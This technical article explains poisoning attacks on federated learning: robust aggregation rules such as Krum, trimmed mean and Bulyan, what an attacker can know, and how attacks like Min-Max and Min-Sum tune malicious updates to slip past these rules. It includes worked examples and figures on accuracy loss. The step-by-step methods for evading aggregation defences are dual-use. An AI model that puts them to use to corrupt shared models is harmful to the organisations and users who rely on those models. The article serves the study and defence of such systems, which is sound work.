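# What a Poisoning Attacker Knows in Federated Learning: Full, Partial and Historical Knowledge of Benign Updates

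## Federated learning, robust aggregation and what an attacker can know

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. A client may be a phone, a bank or a hospital. Google uses the method for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri and WeBank for credit-risk prediction, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study of attacks under the conditions of deployed systems. A central server coordinates the training. It sees only the changes to the model that clients send back, not their data, so an attacker who controls a client can send a change designed to do harm, which is called poisoning.

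The usual defence is a robust aggregation rule, which combines the clients' contributions in a way that limits what a few malicious clients can do. Researchers test these rules against simulated attackers and must decide what each attacker can see. An attacker that sees every honest contribution before sending its own can make its contribution resemble them more easily than one that has to guess their values. Two tests of the same rule can therefore give different results without either being wrong, and the discrepancy is hard to spot because papers use the same terms for different assumptions.

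### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them, each with three steps.

1. The server picks $n$ of the $N$ clients and sends them the current global model, a long vector of parameters $w^t$.
2. Each picked client $k$ trains that model further on its own data $D_k$, arrives at a local model $w_k^t$, and sends back the difference $u_k = w_k^t - w^t$. This difference is the client update.
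3. The server combines the updates with its aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ and moves the global model: $w^{t+1} = w^t + \eta\,\mathcal{A}(u_1,\dots,u_n)$, where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate.

In some papers the clients send gradients or whole local models instead. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) note in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that this makes no difference for the rules below. A benign update is one that a client outside the attacker's control computes honestly. A compromised client is one whose data and updates the attacker controls.

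Federated learning deployments are either cross-silo or cross-device. A cross-silo deployment has tens to hundreds of clients, typically organisations, and all of them take part in every round. A cross-device deployment may have millions of phones as clients, and the server samples a small number of them each round.

### Why a plain average fails

The simplest rule is the mean of the updates. If an attacker controls client 1 out of $n$ clients and knows the sum $S$ of the other updates, it can make the mean equal any vector $v$ by sending $u_1 = nv - S$. The server then computes $(u_1 + S)/n = v$.

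An attacker needs to know $S$, the other clients' updates, to hit $v$ exactly, but can wreck the model without knowing it. A large enough vector swamps $S$ whatever its value, so Shejwalkar and colleagues multiply their malicious update by a constant such as $10^{20}$. Knowing the benign updates therefore gives a destructive attacker almost no advantage against a plain average, but it starts to matter once the server filters the updates it receives.

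Weighting the clients differently does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant (in distributed computing, a machine that may send anything). Sampling offers some protection, because the attacker can act only in rounds when the server picks a compromised client. If one client in 10,000 is compromised and the server draws 50 per round, that happens in about one round in 200.

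### The standard robust rules

Let $m$ be the largest number of compromised clients that the server expects among the $n$ in a round.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in the same paper, keeps a single update and throws the rest away. For each update $u_i$ the server finds the $n-m-2$ other updates closest to it, a set $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 .$$

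The update with the lowest score becomes the aggregate. A malicious update can be selected only if it is close to many others, which is supposed to limit the harm. The convergence guarantee requires $m < (n-2)/2$.

Multi-Krum discards fewer updates than Krum because it averages several instead of selecting one. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) describes it as running Krum repeatedly. The server moves each selected update into a selection set $\mathcal{S}$ and reruns Krum on the rest until $\mathcal{S}$ holds $c$ updates, where $n-c > 2m+2$. It then outputs the average $\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i\in \mathcal{S}} u_i$. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) scores all the updates once and averages the $q$ with the lowest scores, so $q=1$ gives a form of Krum.

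Trimmed mean and median work on one coordinate (one model parameter) at a time. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, gave the definitions that later papers use. For coordinate $k$ the server sorts the $n$ values, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the set $U_k$ that is left:

$$\mathrm{TrMean}_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i \in U_k} u_{i,k}, \qquad \mathrm{Median}_k = \mathrm{med}\{u_{1,k},\dots,u_{n,k}\}.$$

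Experimenters commonly set $b = m$.

Bulyan combines the two approaches to counter an attack on Krum that uses knowledge of the benign updates. Benign updates differ a little in every coordinate, and over $d$ coordinates these differences add up to a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$. *Cronus* (2019) describes how an attacker who sees all the benign updates can exploit this by copying their average in every coordinate but one and putting a very large value in the remaining one. The malicious update as a whole is still no further from the benign updates than they are from each other.

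Bulyan therefore filters twice. The server first selects $\theta = n-2m$ updates by repeated use of Krum. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the $\theta - 2m$ selected values nearest to their median, a set $M_k$:

$$\mathrm{Bulyan}_k = \frac{1}{\theta-2m}\sum_{i\in M_k} u_{i,k}.$$

*FedGraM* (2025) uses these sizes, while *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses $n-2m-2$ and $n-4m-2$, so two experiments on "Bulyan" may run slightly different rules. The guarantee requires $n \ge 4m+3$, so fewer than a quarter of the clients may be compromised.

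### Krum and trimmed mean on five updates

Suppose five clients train a model with two parameters, and one client, E, is compromised. Here $n=5$ and $m=1$, so each Krum score is the sum of the squared distances to the two nearest neighbours. The honest clients' updates average $(1.75, 1.75)$. E sends $(-10,-10)$ in the crude attack and $(1.5, 0.2)$ in the careful one.

| Client | Update | Krum score, crude attack | Krum score, careful attack |
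|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 5 | 1.89 |
| B | (2, 1) | 3 | 1.89 |
| C | (1, 3) | 9 | 9 |
| D | (3, 2) | 7 | 7 |
| E | crude or careful | 507 | 1.78 |

Under the crude attack, a plain average gives $(-0.6,-0.6)$, which moves the model backwards. Krum and trimmed mean both withstand the attack. Krum returns B's update, $(2,1)$. Trimmed mean with $b=1$ sorts the first coordinate as $-10, 1, 1, 2, 3$, drops the lowest and highest values, and averages the rest to 1.33. The second coordinate has the same five values, so the result is $(1.33, 1.33)$.

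The careful attack beats Krum. E places its update below A and B and midway between them, which gives it the lowest score of the five. The server therefore adopts $(1.5, 0.2)$ as the aggregate, and the second coordinate falls from 1.75 to 0.2. If E had gone slightly further, to $(1.5, 0.1)$, its score would have been 2.12 against 2.06 for A and B, and Krum would have chosen an honest update. The threshold for E's second coordinate is about 0.13, and it depends on exactly where A and B are. An attacker who can see A and B can place its update just above this threshold, while one who has to guess their positions must choose a less extreme update or risk rejection.

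Trimmed mean returns $(1.5, 1.33)$ under the careful attack. The second coordinate is the same as before because the server discards the lowest value, whether it is $-10$ or 0.2. So how much exact knowledge helps the attacker may well depend on the aggregation rule.

### Attacks and how to measure them

The attacks discussed here are untargeted model poisoning attacks. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, so that the model becomes useless or merely worse than a competitor's. In model poisoning, the attacker directly chooses each number in the malicious update.

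In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the training data on the compromised clients, for instance by swapping labels, and the clients then train on it as usual. This limits the updates the attacker can produce, since some correspond to no possible dataset, but the attacker doesn't need to break into the training software.

A backdoor attack instead aims to make the model give an answer the attacker has chosen whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and behave normally on all other inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor measure of whether a backdoor has worked.

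Researchers commonly measure untargeted attacks by their attack impact. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr define it as $I = A - A^*$, where $A$ is the accuracy of the global model without the attack and $A^*$ is its accuracy under the attack. The impact is expressed in percentage points.

Attack impact, the drop in accuracy an attack causes, depends on how accurate the model was without the attack, so the rule with the larger impact can still end up with the better model. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the strongest attacker tested compromises a fifth of the clients. It lowers trimmed mean's accuracy by 45.8 points, from 67.7 to 21.9 per cent, and Krum's by 43.6 points, from 53.5 to 9.9 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes.

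In the production study, Shejwalkar and colleagues take both accuracies as the maximum over all training rounds. If a model trains well for a while and then collapses when the server first samples a compromised client, the score reflects its accuracy before the collapse. This probably makes plain averaging in particular look more robust than it is, since the same study finds that a single malicious update stops all further learning under that rule.

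### Levels of knowledge

An attacker with full knowledge sees every benign update in the current round before sending its own. Fang and colleagues assume the attacker knows every client's training data and local model, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assume it knows only the updates. Knowing the data is a stronger assumption, because the attacker can then compute the benign updates for any global model, including models it expects in later rounds.

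Under partial knowledge, the attacker sees only honest updates computed on compromised clients' data. It averages these to estimate the honest average, then adds a harmful perturbation to this reference update. If all clients' data come from the same distribution (iid data), honest updates vary around a common mean with some standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average of $m$ independent updates differs from that mean by about $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. With ten compromised clients, the error is roughly a third of $\sigma$. If clients' data differ in distribution (non-iid data), the compromised clients may be unrepresentative, and part of the error can remain however the attacker combines their updates.

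An attacker with history-only knowledge has no current benign updates and relies on information from earlier rounds. Rearranging the server's step gives $\mathcal{A}(u_1,\dots,u_n) = (w^{t+1}-w^t)/\eta$, so anyone who received two successive global models can compute the last round's aggregate, up to the factor $\eta$, without any training data. This suits an attacker who registers fake clients instead of breaking into real ones, because a fake client may have no genuine data from which to compute an honest update. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for repairing poisoned models, considers the possibility of fake clients.

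The most limited attacker knows only its own device's dataset, one honest update per round, and the global model whenever the server selects the device. In the data-poisoning setting that Shejwalkar and colleagues call "nobox", the attacker changes the data on the device but cannot even read the model that the device trains.

### The rule and the share of compromised clients

Whether the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule is a separate question. If the rule is Krum, for example, an attacker who knows this can run Krum on its own machine, as in the example above, and adjust the malicious update until Krum selects it. Fang and colleagues point out that a provider may publish its rule to win trust, but platforms can also conceal the rule or its parameters. An attacker who does not know the rule can tailor its update to a likely one and hope that the damage carries over to the real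 one, which Fang and colleagues found it does to varying degrees.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr define four attackers by whether they know the aggregation rule (AGR) and the benign updates. The *agr-updates* attacker knows both, the *agr-only* attacker knows only the rule, the *updates-only* attacker knows only the benign updates, and the *agnostic* attacker knows neither. The agr-only and agnostic attackers still compute honest updates from real data on the compromised clients, which in the CIFAR10 experiments are ten of the fifty clients, with 1,000 images each. An attacker with fake clients or a single phone has far less, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr overstate when they call the agnostic attacker the weakest possible in federated learning.

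The share of compromised clients is a third assumption, and under partial knowledge it also affects how much the attacker knows. Under full knowledge, adding compromised clients only adds malicious updates. Under partial knowledge, it also adds honest updates to the attacker's sample, which makes the reference update more accurate. An experiment that gives a partial-knowledge attacker 20 per cent of the clients therefore gives it a generous amount of knowledge as well as a generous number of clients. Critics of such tests consider 0.01 per cent closer to what a model-poisoning attacker could achieve.

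### The same words for different attackers

Much of the literature classifies what an attacker knows only as "full" or "partial" knowledge. Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, add "no knowledge". Different papers use these labels to mean different things.

| Work | Term | Whose data or updates the attacker sees | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
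| Yin and colleagues | complete knowledge of the system | everyone's | known |
| Fang and colleagues | full | data and local models of all clients | separate assumption |
| Fang and colleagues | partial | data and local models of compromised clients | separate assumption |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | agr-updates / updates-only | updates of benign clients | known / unknown |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | agr-only / agnostic | honest updates on compromised clients' data | known / unknown |
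| Wei and colleagues | full | data and local models of all clients | known |
| Wei and colleagues | partial | data and local models of compromised clients | known |
| Wei and colleagues | none | data and local models of compromised clients | unknown |
| Cao and colleagues | full | data and updates of all clients | known |
| Cao and colleagues | partial | data and updates of compromised clients | unknown |
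| Shejwalkar and colleagues | full | data of all clients | not part of the term |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | partial | data of compromised clients | not part of the term; known in both settings they test |

Papers use different names for an attacker who has the compromised clients' honest updates but does not know the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call this attacker "agnostic", Cao and colleagues call it "partial" and Wei and colleagues call it "no knowledge". "Partial knowledge" results in the last two papers therefore describe different attackers, because only the one in Wei and colleagues can test an attack against the rule before submitting it.

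Under the definitions in *FedRecover*, an attacker who moves from partial to full knowledge gains both the benign updates and the aggregation rule. A stronger attack under full knowledge could therefore come from either or both. Cao and colleagues attribute the two settings to Fang and colleagues, who had treated knowledge of the rule separately. Three researchers worked on both papers.

From here on, full and partial knowledge refer only to the benign updates, and knowledge of the rule is stated separately.

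### Honest updates from clients the server did not pick

At least in cross-device learning, an attacker with partial knowledge and three compromised clients in a round may have many more than three honest updates to work from.

An honest update depends on the current global model, the client's data and the training settings: $u_k = \mathrm{Train}(w^t, D_k) - w^t$. It does not depend on whether the server picked client $k$. Once the server sends $w^t$ to a single compromised client, the attacker can train the model on its own machine with the data of every compromised client, picked or not. It needs copies of those datasets, a mild requirement for someone who already controls the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow compromised clients to exchange data and updates, and their attack formula uses separate counts for the compromised clients picked in the round ($m$) and the honest updates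 available to the attacker ($n'$).

For FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with 3,400 clients, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sample 60 clients per round and assume that 20 per cent of clients are malicious. The attacker therefore controls 680 clients, but only about 12 of them are sampled in a round, alongside 48 benign ones. Using the data from all 680, the attacker could compute 680 honest updates, about 14 times the number of benign updates the server receives in that round. If 0.01 per cent of a population of 34,000 clients were compromised, the attacker could compute only three honest updates.

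Training draws random batches of data, so the attacker gets a plausible honest update for each dataset rather than the exact one the client would have sent. It also has to finish training before the round closes. If the server picks none of the attacker's clients, the attacker has no current model to train, though it also has no update to send in that round. It can never compute a particular benign client's update, because that depends on data it has never seen.

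## The case for assuming the attacker sees every benign update

Researchers assume full knowledge so that they can learn how well an aggregation rule holds up without first having to guess what an attacker can find out. They do not necessarily think that real attackers have such knowledge. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that an attacker who knows both the benign updates and the aggregation rule has "limited practical significance". *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), an early study of robust rules, tests an attacker who knows every honest gradient but notes that such knowledge "can be difficult in practice".

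### The Byzantine fault model

The assumption comes from distributed computing, where engineers want a group of machines to keep working after some fail, but cannot list every way a machine might fail. The Byzantine fault model, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease set out in 1982, therefore does not restrict what a faulty machine sends. The model covers accidents as well as attacks, and Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and biased data samples as possible causes of faults.

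Two papers from 2017 brought the model into machine learning. In the Krum paper, Blanchard and colleagues write that the Byzantine workers "have full knowledge of the system, including the choice function F" (the aggregation rule) and "the vectors proposed by the other workers". The workers can also collaborate. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu assume that the faulty machines have "complete knowledge of the system", including "all N data samples over the whole system", the programs that the machines and the server run, and "the realization of the random bits generated by the parameter server".

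The last item is why Chen and colleagues reject averaging a random subset of the updates each round as a defence. An attacker who knows the random bits also knows the subset and can prepare for it. Their model also lets the attacker control different machines in different rounds.

The main reason to assume the attacker sees every benign update is that any proven limit on the damage such an attacker can do also holds for attackers with only partial or historical knowledge. An attacker's strategy is a function from what it sees to what it sends, so a fully informed attacker can use any strategy available to a less informed one by ignoring the extra information.

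### What the guarantees cover

Blanchard and colleagues define resilience as follows. Let $g$ be the true gradient. The honest clients send independent vectors with mean $g$, and the malicious vectors may depend on the honest ones in any way. A rule $\mathcal{A}$ is resilient if, for some angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees,

$$\langle \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{A}],\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 > 0,$$

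so that its output points, on average, in roughly the right direction. A second condition keeps the output from varying too wildly.

The proof for Krum does not depend on what the attacker knows. Krum can select a malicious vector only if no honest vector has a lower score. Each honest vector has $m+1$ vectors outside its nearest neighbours, and at most $m$ of these are malicious, so at least one honest vector is at least as far away as every neighbour. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound the honest scores, which in turn bound the distance from the selected malicious vector to the honest ones.

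However, the guarantee holds only if honest gradients are not too noisy. Let $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ be the typical distance between an honest gradient and $g$. Blanchard and colleagues require this distance, multiplied by a factor that depends on $n$ and $m$, to be smaller than $\lVert g\rVert$. For fifty clients of which ten are compromised, the factor is about 19.6, so the typical distance must be less than about a twentieth of the length of $g$. As training approaches a minimum, $g$ shrinks towards zero while the noise remains, and the condition fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", and the attacker can exploit the noise within that region.

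Chen and colleagues instead prove an error bound for a method based on the geometric median. The server sorts the clients into groups, averages the gradients within each group and takes the point with the smallest total distance to these averages. The method tolerates just under half the clients being malicious. With $N$ training examples, the error in the learned parameters falls to the order of $\sqrt{dm/N}$, compared with $\sqrt{d/N}$ when nobody attacks, so ten malicious clients raise the bound by a factor of about three. *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2019) makes the same assumption about the attacker's knowledge and improves the bound to the order of $\sqrt{m/N}+\sqrt{d/N}$. This matches the attack-free rate as long as $m$ is at most of the order of $d$.

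Both results assume iid data and a strongly convex expected loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The losses of neural networks are not strongly convex. The theorem of Chen and colleagues also requires the number of examples in each group to be at least on the order of $d$, the number of parameters. The CIFAR10 training set has 50,000 images, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr put the usual number of parameters in federated learning at around a million. They call convergence guarantees meaningless for such models, because a network under attack can converge to a poor solution.

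### Auditing a rule

Without a usable proof, researchers test an aggregation rule by attacking it in simulation. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defend assuming full knowledge in these tests because it lets a service provider evaluate its own rule. The provider runs the server, so it knows the rule and receives every update. It can therefore simulate a fully informed attacker without estimating what outsiders could learn.

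They did this with their own rule, DnC, which finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates furthest out along it. They designed an attack specifically for DnC, and on the three iid datasets that attack did more damage than any attack designed for other rules.

Designers of defences make the related argument that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows the updates of clients it does not control. The server has no information about how many attackers there are or how much data each client has, and it has no clean dataset against which to check the updates. These assumptions favour the attacker, so if they are wrong, a real deployment should be safer than the test suggests.

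Cryptographers similarly assume that the enemy knows the cipher but not the key. This analogy is a stronger reason to assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule than to assume that it sees the benign updates. A rule, like a cipher, may stay in use for a long time and eventually leak, whereas the benign updates are new in every round.

### The general attack

The attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built for these tests starts from the average $\bar u$ of the benign updates the attacker knows, which under full knowledge means all of them. The attacker shifts this reference update by a scale $\gamma$ along a perturbation direction $p$:

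$$u_{\text{mal}} = \bar u + \gamma\, p .$$

Ideally it would choose $\gamma$ and $p$ together so as to push the server's aggregate as far as possible from $\bar u$:

$$\max_{\gamma,\,p}\; \bigl\lVert\, \bar u - \mathcal{A}(\underbrace{u_{\text{mal}},\dots,u_{\text{mal}}}_{m},\,u_{m+1},\dots,u_n)\bigr\rVert .$$

Robust rules are generally not differentiable, because they sort and select, so the usual gradient-based methods do not work on this problem. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simplify it by fixing $p$ and searching only for $\gamma$. They use three directions:

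- The inverse unit vector, $p=-\bar u/\lVert\bar u\rVert$, points straight back against the benign average.
- The inverse standard deviation, $p=-\mathrm{std}(u_i)$, lowers each coordinate in proportion to how much the benign updates differ there, since a larger shift is less conspicuous where they already disagree.
- The inverse sign, $p=-\mathrm{sign}(\bar u)$, moves every coordinate by the same amount against the sign of its average.

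The choice of direction greatly affects the damage. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR10, the standard-deviation direction reduced the model's accuracy by 36.8 points, while the other two reduced it by 14.2 and 16.3. To choose a direction, the attacker simulates a smaller federation, for example with 24 clients instead of 100, and picks the one that does the most damage there.

The best $\gamma$ depends on the rule. Krum outputs a single update, so the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still selects the malicious one. All compromised clients send the same update because the zero distance between identical copies lowers their scores. Trimmed mean does not select any client's update as a whole, so the attacker directly maximises the distance between $\bar u$ and the trimmed mean.

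### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An attacker who does not know the rule cannot run it to check a candidate. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give this attacker a substitute condition, which is to stay about as close to the benign updates as they are to one another. The Min-Max attack takes the largest $\gamma$ for which the malicious update is no further from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other:

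$$\max_i \lVert u_{\text{mal}}-u_i\rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert .$$

The Min-Sum attack uses sums of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert u_{\text{mal}}-u_i\rVert^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2 .$$

The second condition, Min-Sum, only requires that the malicious update be no further from the benign average $\bar u$ than the most distant benign update is. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to the benign updates equals a constant plus the number of updates times the squared distance from that point to $\bar u$. The attacker can therefore calculate the largest allowed $\gamma$ directly, as $\max_i\lVert u_i-\bar u\rVert/\lVert p\rVert$.

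### Searching for the scale

For the other conditions, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr search by trial and error. The attacker starts with a large $\gamma$ and a step of half that size. If the current $\gamma$ meets the condition, the attacker records it and adds half a step; otherwise the attacker subtracts half a step. The attacker then halves the step and tries again, until $\gamma$ is close enough to the last recorded success. In the published procedure, the moves add up to at most half the starting value, so the search never reaches the right $\gamma$ if it is less than half the starting value.

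The five clients from the earlier example can illustrate a search against Krum. Client E is compromised. The honest updates are A $(1,1)$, B $(2,1)$, C $(1,3)$ and D $(3,2)$, and their average is $(1.75,1.75)$. The inverse unit vector is $(-0.71,-0.71)$. The other two directions point the same way because both coordinates have the same average and spread. The search starts at $\gamma=1.6$ with a step of 0.8. Among the honest updates, A has the lowest Krum score throughout the search.

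| $\gamma$ | E's update | E's Krum score | A's Krum score | Krum selects | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | (0.62, 0.62) | 2.34 | 1.29 | A | down 0.4 |
| 1.2 | (0.90, 0.90) | 1.24 | 1.02 | A | down 0.2 |
| 1.0 | (1.04, 1.04) | 0.92 | 1.00 | E | up 0.1 |
| 1.1 | (0.97, 0.97) | 1.06 | 1.00 | A | down 0.05 |
| 1.05 | (1.01, 1.01) | 0.99 | 1.00 | E | up 0.025 |

The search converges to $\gamma\approx1.06$, where E's update coincides with A's. An older method by Fang and colleagues halves $\gamma$ until Krum accepts the update. Starting from the same value, it would have stopped at 0.8.

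Min-Max also stops at 1.06 in this example. Min-Sum allows 1.46, which gives the update $(0.72,0.72)$, and Krum rejects it. Which attack is stricter depends on where the benign updates lie, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter of the two.

Against trimmed mean, the attacker barely needs to search for $\gamma$. Any $\gamma$ above 1.06 puts both of E's values below the honest ones and gives the same result as the crude attack, so overshooting does not weaken the attack.

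### The inner-product attack

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) had already used a simpler attack of the same form, in which every compromised client sends $-\varepsilon\bar u$, a multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. This corresponds to the inverse unit vector with $\gamma=(1+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar u\rVert$. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* uses one formula for both this attack and "A Little Is Enough", which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average.

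The attacker tries to make the inner product of the aggregate and the true gradient negative, so that the model moves in the wrong direction. Xie and colleagues point out that this can happen even when an aggregation rule keeps its output close to the true gradient, because the gradient near a minimum is so small that a slight error can reverse the output's direction.

They illustrate this with one-dimensional gradients. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three malicious clients send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the three malicious values are identical and close to the two lowest honest values. If the attackers had sent −2.2 instead, Krum would have selected 0.14.

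The median has the opposite weakness. If the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the malicious ones are −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is positive. Against the median, the attacker can send values as extreme as it likes.

In experiments on CIFAR10 with 25 clients, Xie and colleagues defeated the median with 12 compromised clients and Krum with 11, close to the most that either rule is supposed to tolerate. Krum failed when $\varepsilon$ was small and at $\varepsilon=1$, but withstood the attack when $\varepsilon$ was large. These results don't contradict the theorem for Krum, because its noise condition no longer holds near a minimum.

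### Why full knowledge is not the worst case

Krum had passed earlier tests against fully informed attackers. According to Xie and colleagues, the "omniscient" attacker in Blanchard and colleagues' experiments sent the reversed gradient, scaled to a large length. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* reports a similar test in which six of twenty clients sent the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by $10^{20}$. Krum converged more slowly but to the same accuracy. The inner-product attack defeats Krum using the same information and the same direction as these attacks, changing only the length of the vector it sends.

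Even when the attacker sees every benign update, a test measures the damage from only one strategy. Its result is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, the most damage any strategy could do with that information. The gap can be large. On CIFAR10, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered Krum's accuracy by 21.8 points, half as much as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack did with the same knowledge.

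We have no reason to think the newer attack closed the gap entirely. It uses one of three directions, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr leave the search for the best direction to future work. In the five-client example, none of the three moves the aggregate more than 1.06 from the honest average. Krum would also select the update $(1.5, 0.14)$, which is 1.63 away. An attacker with the same information could therefore do about 50% more damage, measured by the attack's own objective. Against trimmed mean, however, no other update by E would move the aggregate further in this example than one in the fixed direction.

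The objective, the aggregate's distance from $\bar u$, is only a proxy for lost accuracy. A large distance may not hurt the model, and against Krum on the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset, the unit-vector direction raised accuracy by 4.7 points. The attack also maximises the distance one round at a time, so it cannot accept less damage in one round to do more later, as multi-round attacks do.

Sending identical updates is another restriction on the attacker. It helps against Krum, but Wan and colleagues reject any update whose cosine similarity to another client's exceeds 0.8, on the grounds that honest updates are rarely so alike. Identical updates have a similarity of 1, so this filter rejects them whenever at least two compromised clients take part. An attacker who knew about the filter would presumably vary its updates.

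Robustness to a fully informed attacker guarantees robustness to less informed ones only when it is proved, because a proof covers every strategy the attacker could use. An aggregation rule that withstands one fully informed attack in a test can still do worse against a less informed attacker with a better method.

In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments on FEMNIST, with every benign update known, the attack tailored to trimmed mean reduced accuracy by 24.3 points, while Min-Max, which does not use the aggregation rule, reduced it by 29.7. An attacker who knows the rule could also run Min-Max, which suggests that 24.3 points is not the most damage such an attacker could do. Some of the difference may be chance, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute a reversal of 3.9 points elsewhere in their results to randomness.

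### What later attacks added

Later work has found weaknesses that the 2021 attack missed. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies newer rules, including FLAME and MDAM. FLAME shortens overly long updates and discards those that point in unusual directions. In MDAM, clients send running averages of their gradients, and the server keeps the most tightly packed group. The paper reports that an untargeted attack based on the 2021 method completely fails against both rules.

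Their own attack succeeds by starting instead with a fully poisoned update and moving it towards the benign average only until it passes the filter. For FLAME, the attacker stops once the update's angle to every benign update is no wider than the widest angle between two benign updates. The comparison with the 2021 attack is not quite fair, because that attack is untargeted and this one is a backdoor attack. But it does show that a rule that survives the 2021 attack under full knowledge is not necessarily safe from other attacks that use the same knowledge.

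*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison because it improves existing attacks, including Min-Max. It observes that earlier attacks alter all the model's parameters, although some matter far more than others, and that defences mostly look at statistics of the whole update. In its method, the attacker picks out a small, important part of the network, called the pill, and applies an existing attack to that part alone. The attacker then inserts the poisoned part into an estimate of a benign update and adjusts the sizes of both parts so that the result looks as benign as possible. In terms of the general attack, this amounts to concentrating the direction $p$ on a few coordinates, which none of the three directions from 2021 does.

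The attacker in this design needs less information than the one Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assumed when they first formulated Min-Max. It uses its access to the compromised clients to train a model on their data and estimate the benign update. Guo and colleagues compared four attacks with and without the addition under nine aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, median, Bulyan and DnC. With the addition, the share of wrong predictions more than doubled on average and rose sevenfold in some cases.

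## The case that full-knowledge tests overstate the danger

A client in federated learning receives the global model but not other clients' updates, so an attacker who controls some clients has no obvious way to see what the others send. Critics of full-knowledge tests conclude that the damage measured in them is a poor guide to the risk in deployed systems.

An attacker who could read the benign updates could often do more than the tests allow. One who reads them on the benign clients' devices has broken into those devices and could also send malicious updates from them. One who reads them at the server could probably change the global model directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point about attackers who control a large share of the clients. They consider an insider at the company behind the app more plausible than an outsider, but an insider would probably control the server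 too. The only other place to read the updates is the network between the clients and the server.

### What compromised clients cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues briefly dismiss full knowledge, arguing that nobody could access every client's data in a production system. Most of their criticism concerns the number of compromised clients. When they wrote, the leading attacks assumed the attacker controlled up to 25 per cent of clients. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones.

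An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, pay for access to an existing botnet, or build a new one by hijacking a popular app. At that price, 250 million phones would cost over $6 billion, while 100,000 phones, or 0.01 per cent of the installations, would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and might need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the attacker could use the same access for bank fraud or ransomware instead.

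They therefore put the practical limit at around 0.01 per cent of clients for model poisoning and 0.1 per cent for data poisoning, which does not require breaking into the device.

### The production-scale experiments

They simulated three cross-device systems to measure the effect of such small shares. FEMNIST has only 3,400 writers, so they split each writer's data into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. The third dataset, Purchase, contains shopping records in 100 classes. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that the paper's introduction reports for plain averaging.

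| Dataset | Clients | Sampled per round | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The attacks included projected gradient ascent, a new attack that needs only partial knowledge. The attacker trains the global model on the compromised clients' data to increase its errors. It then scales the update to the average length of the honest updates it can compute, and searches for the multiple that moves the server's aggregate furthest. The attack replaces the three fixed perturbation directions of the 2021 attack with one fitted to the current model and data.

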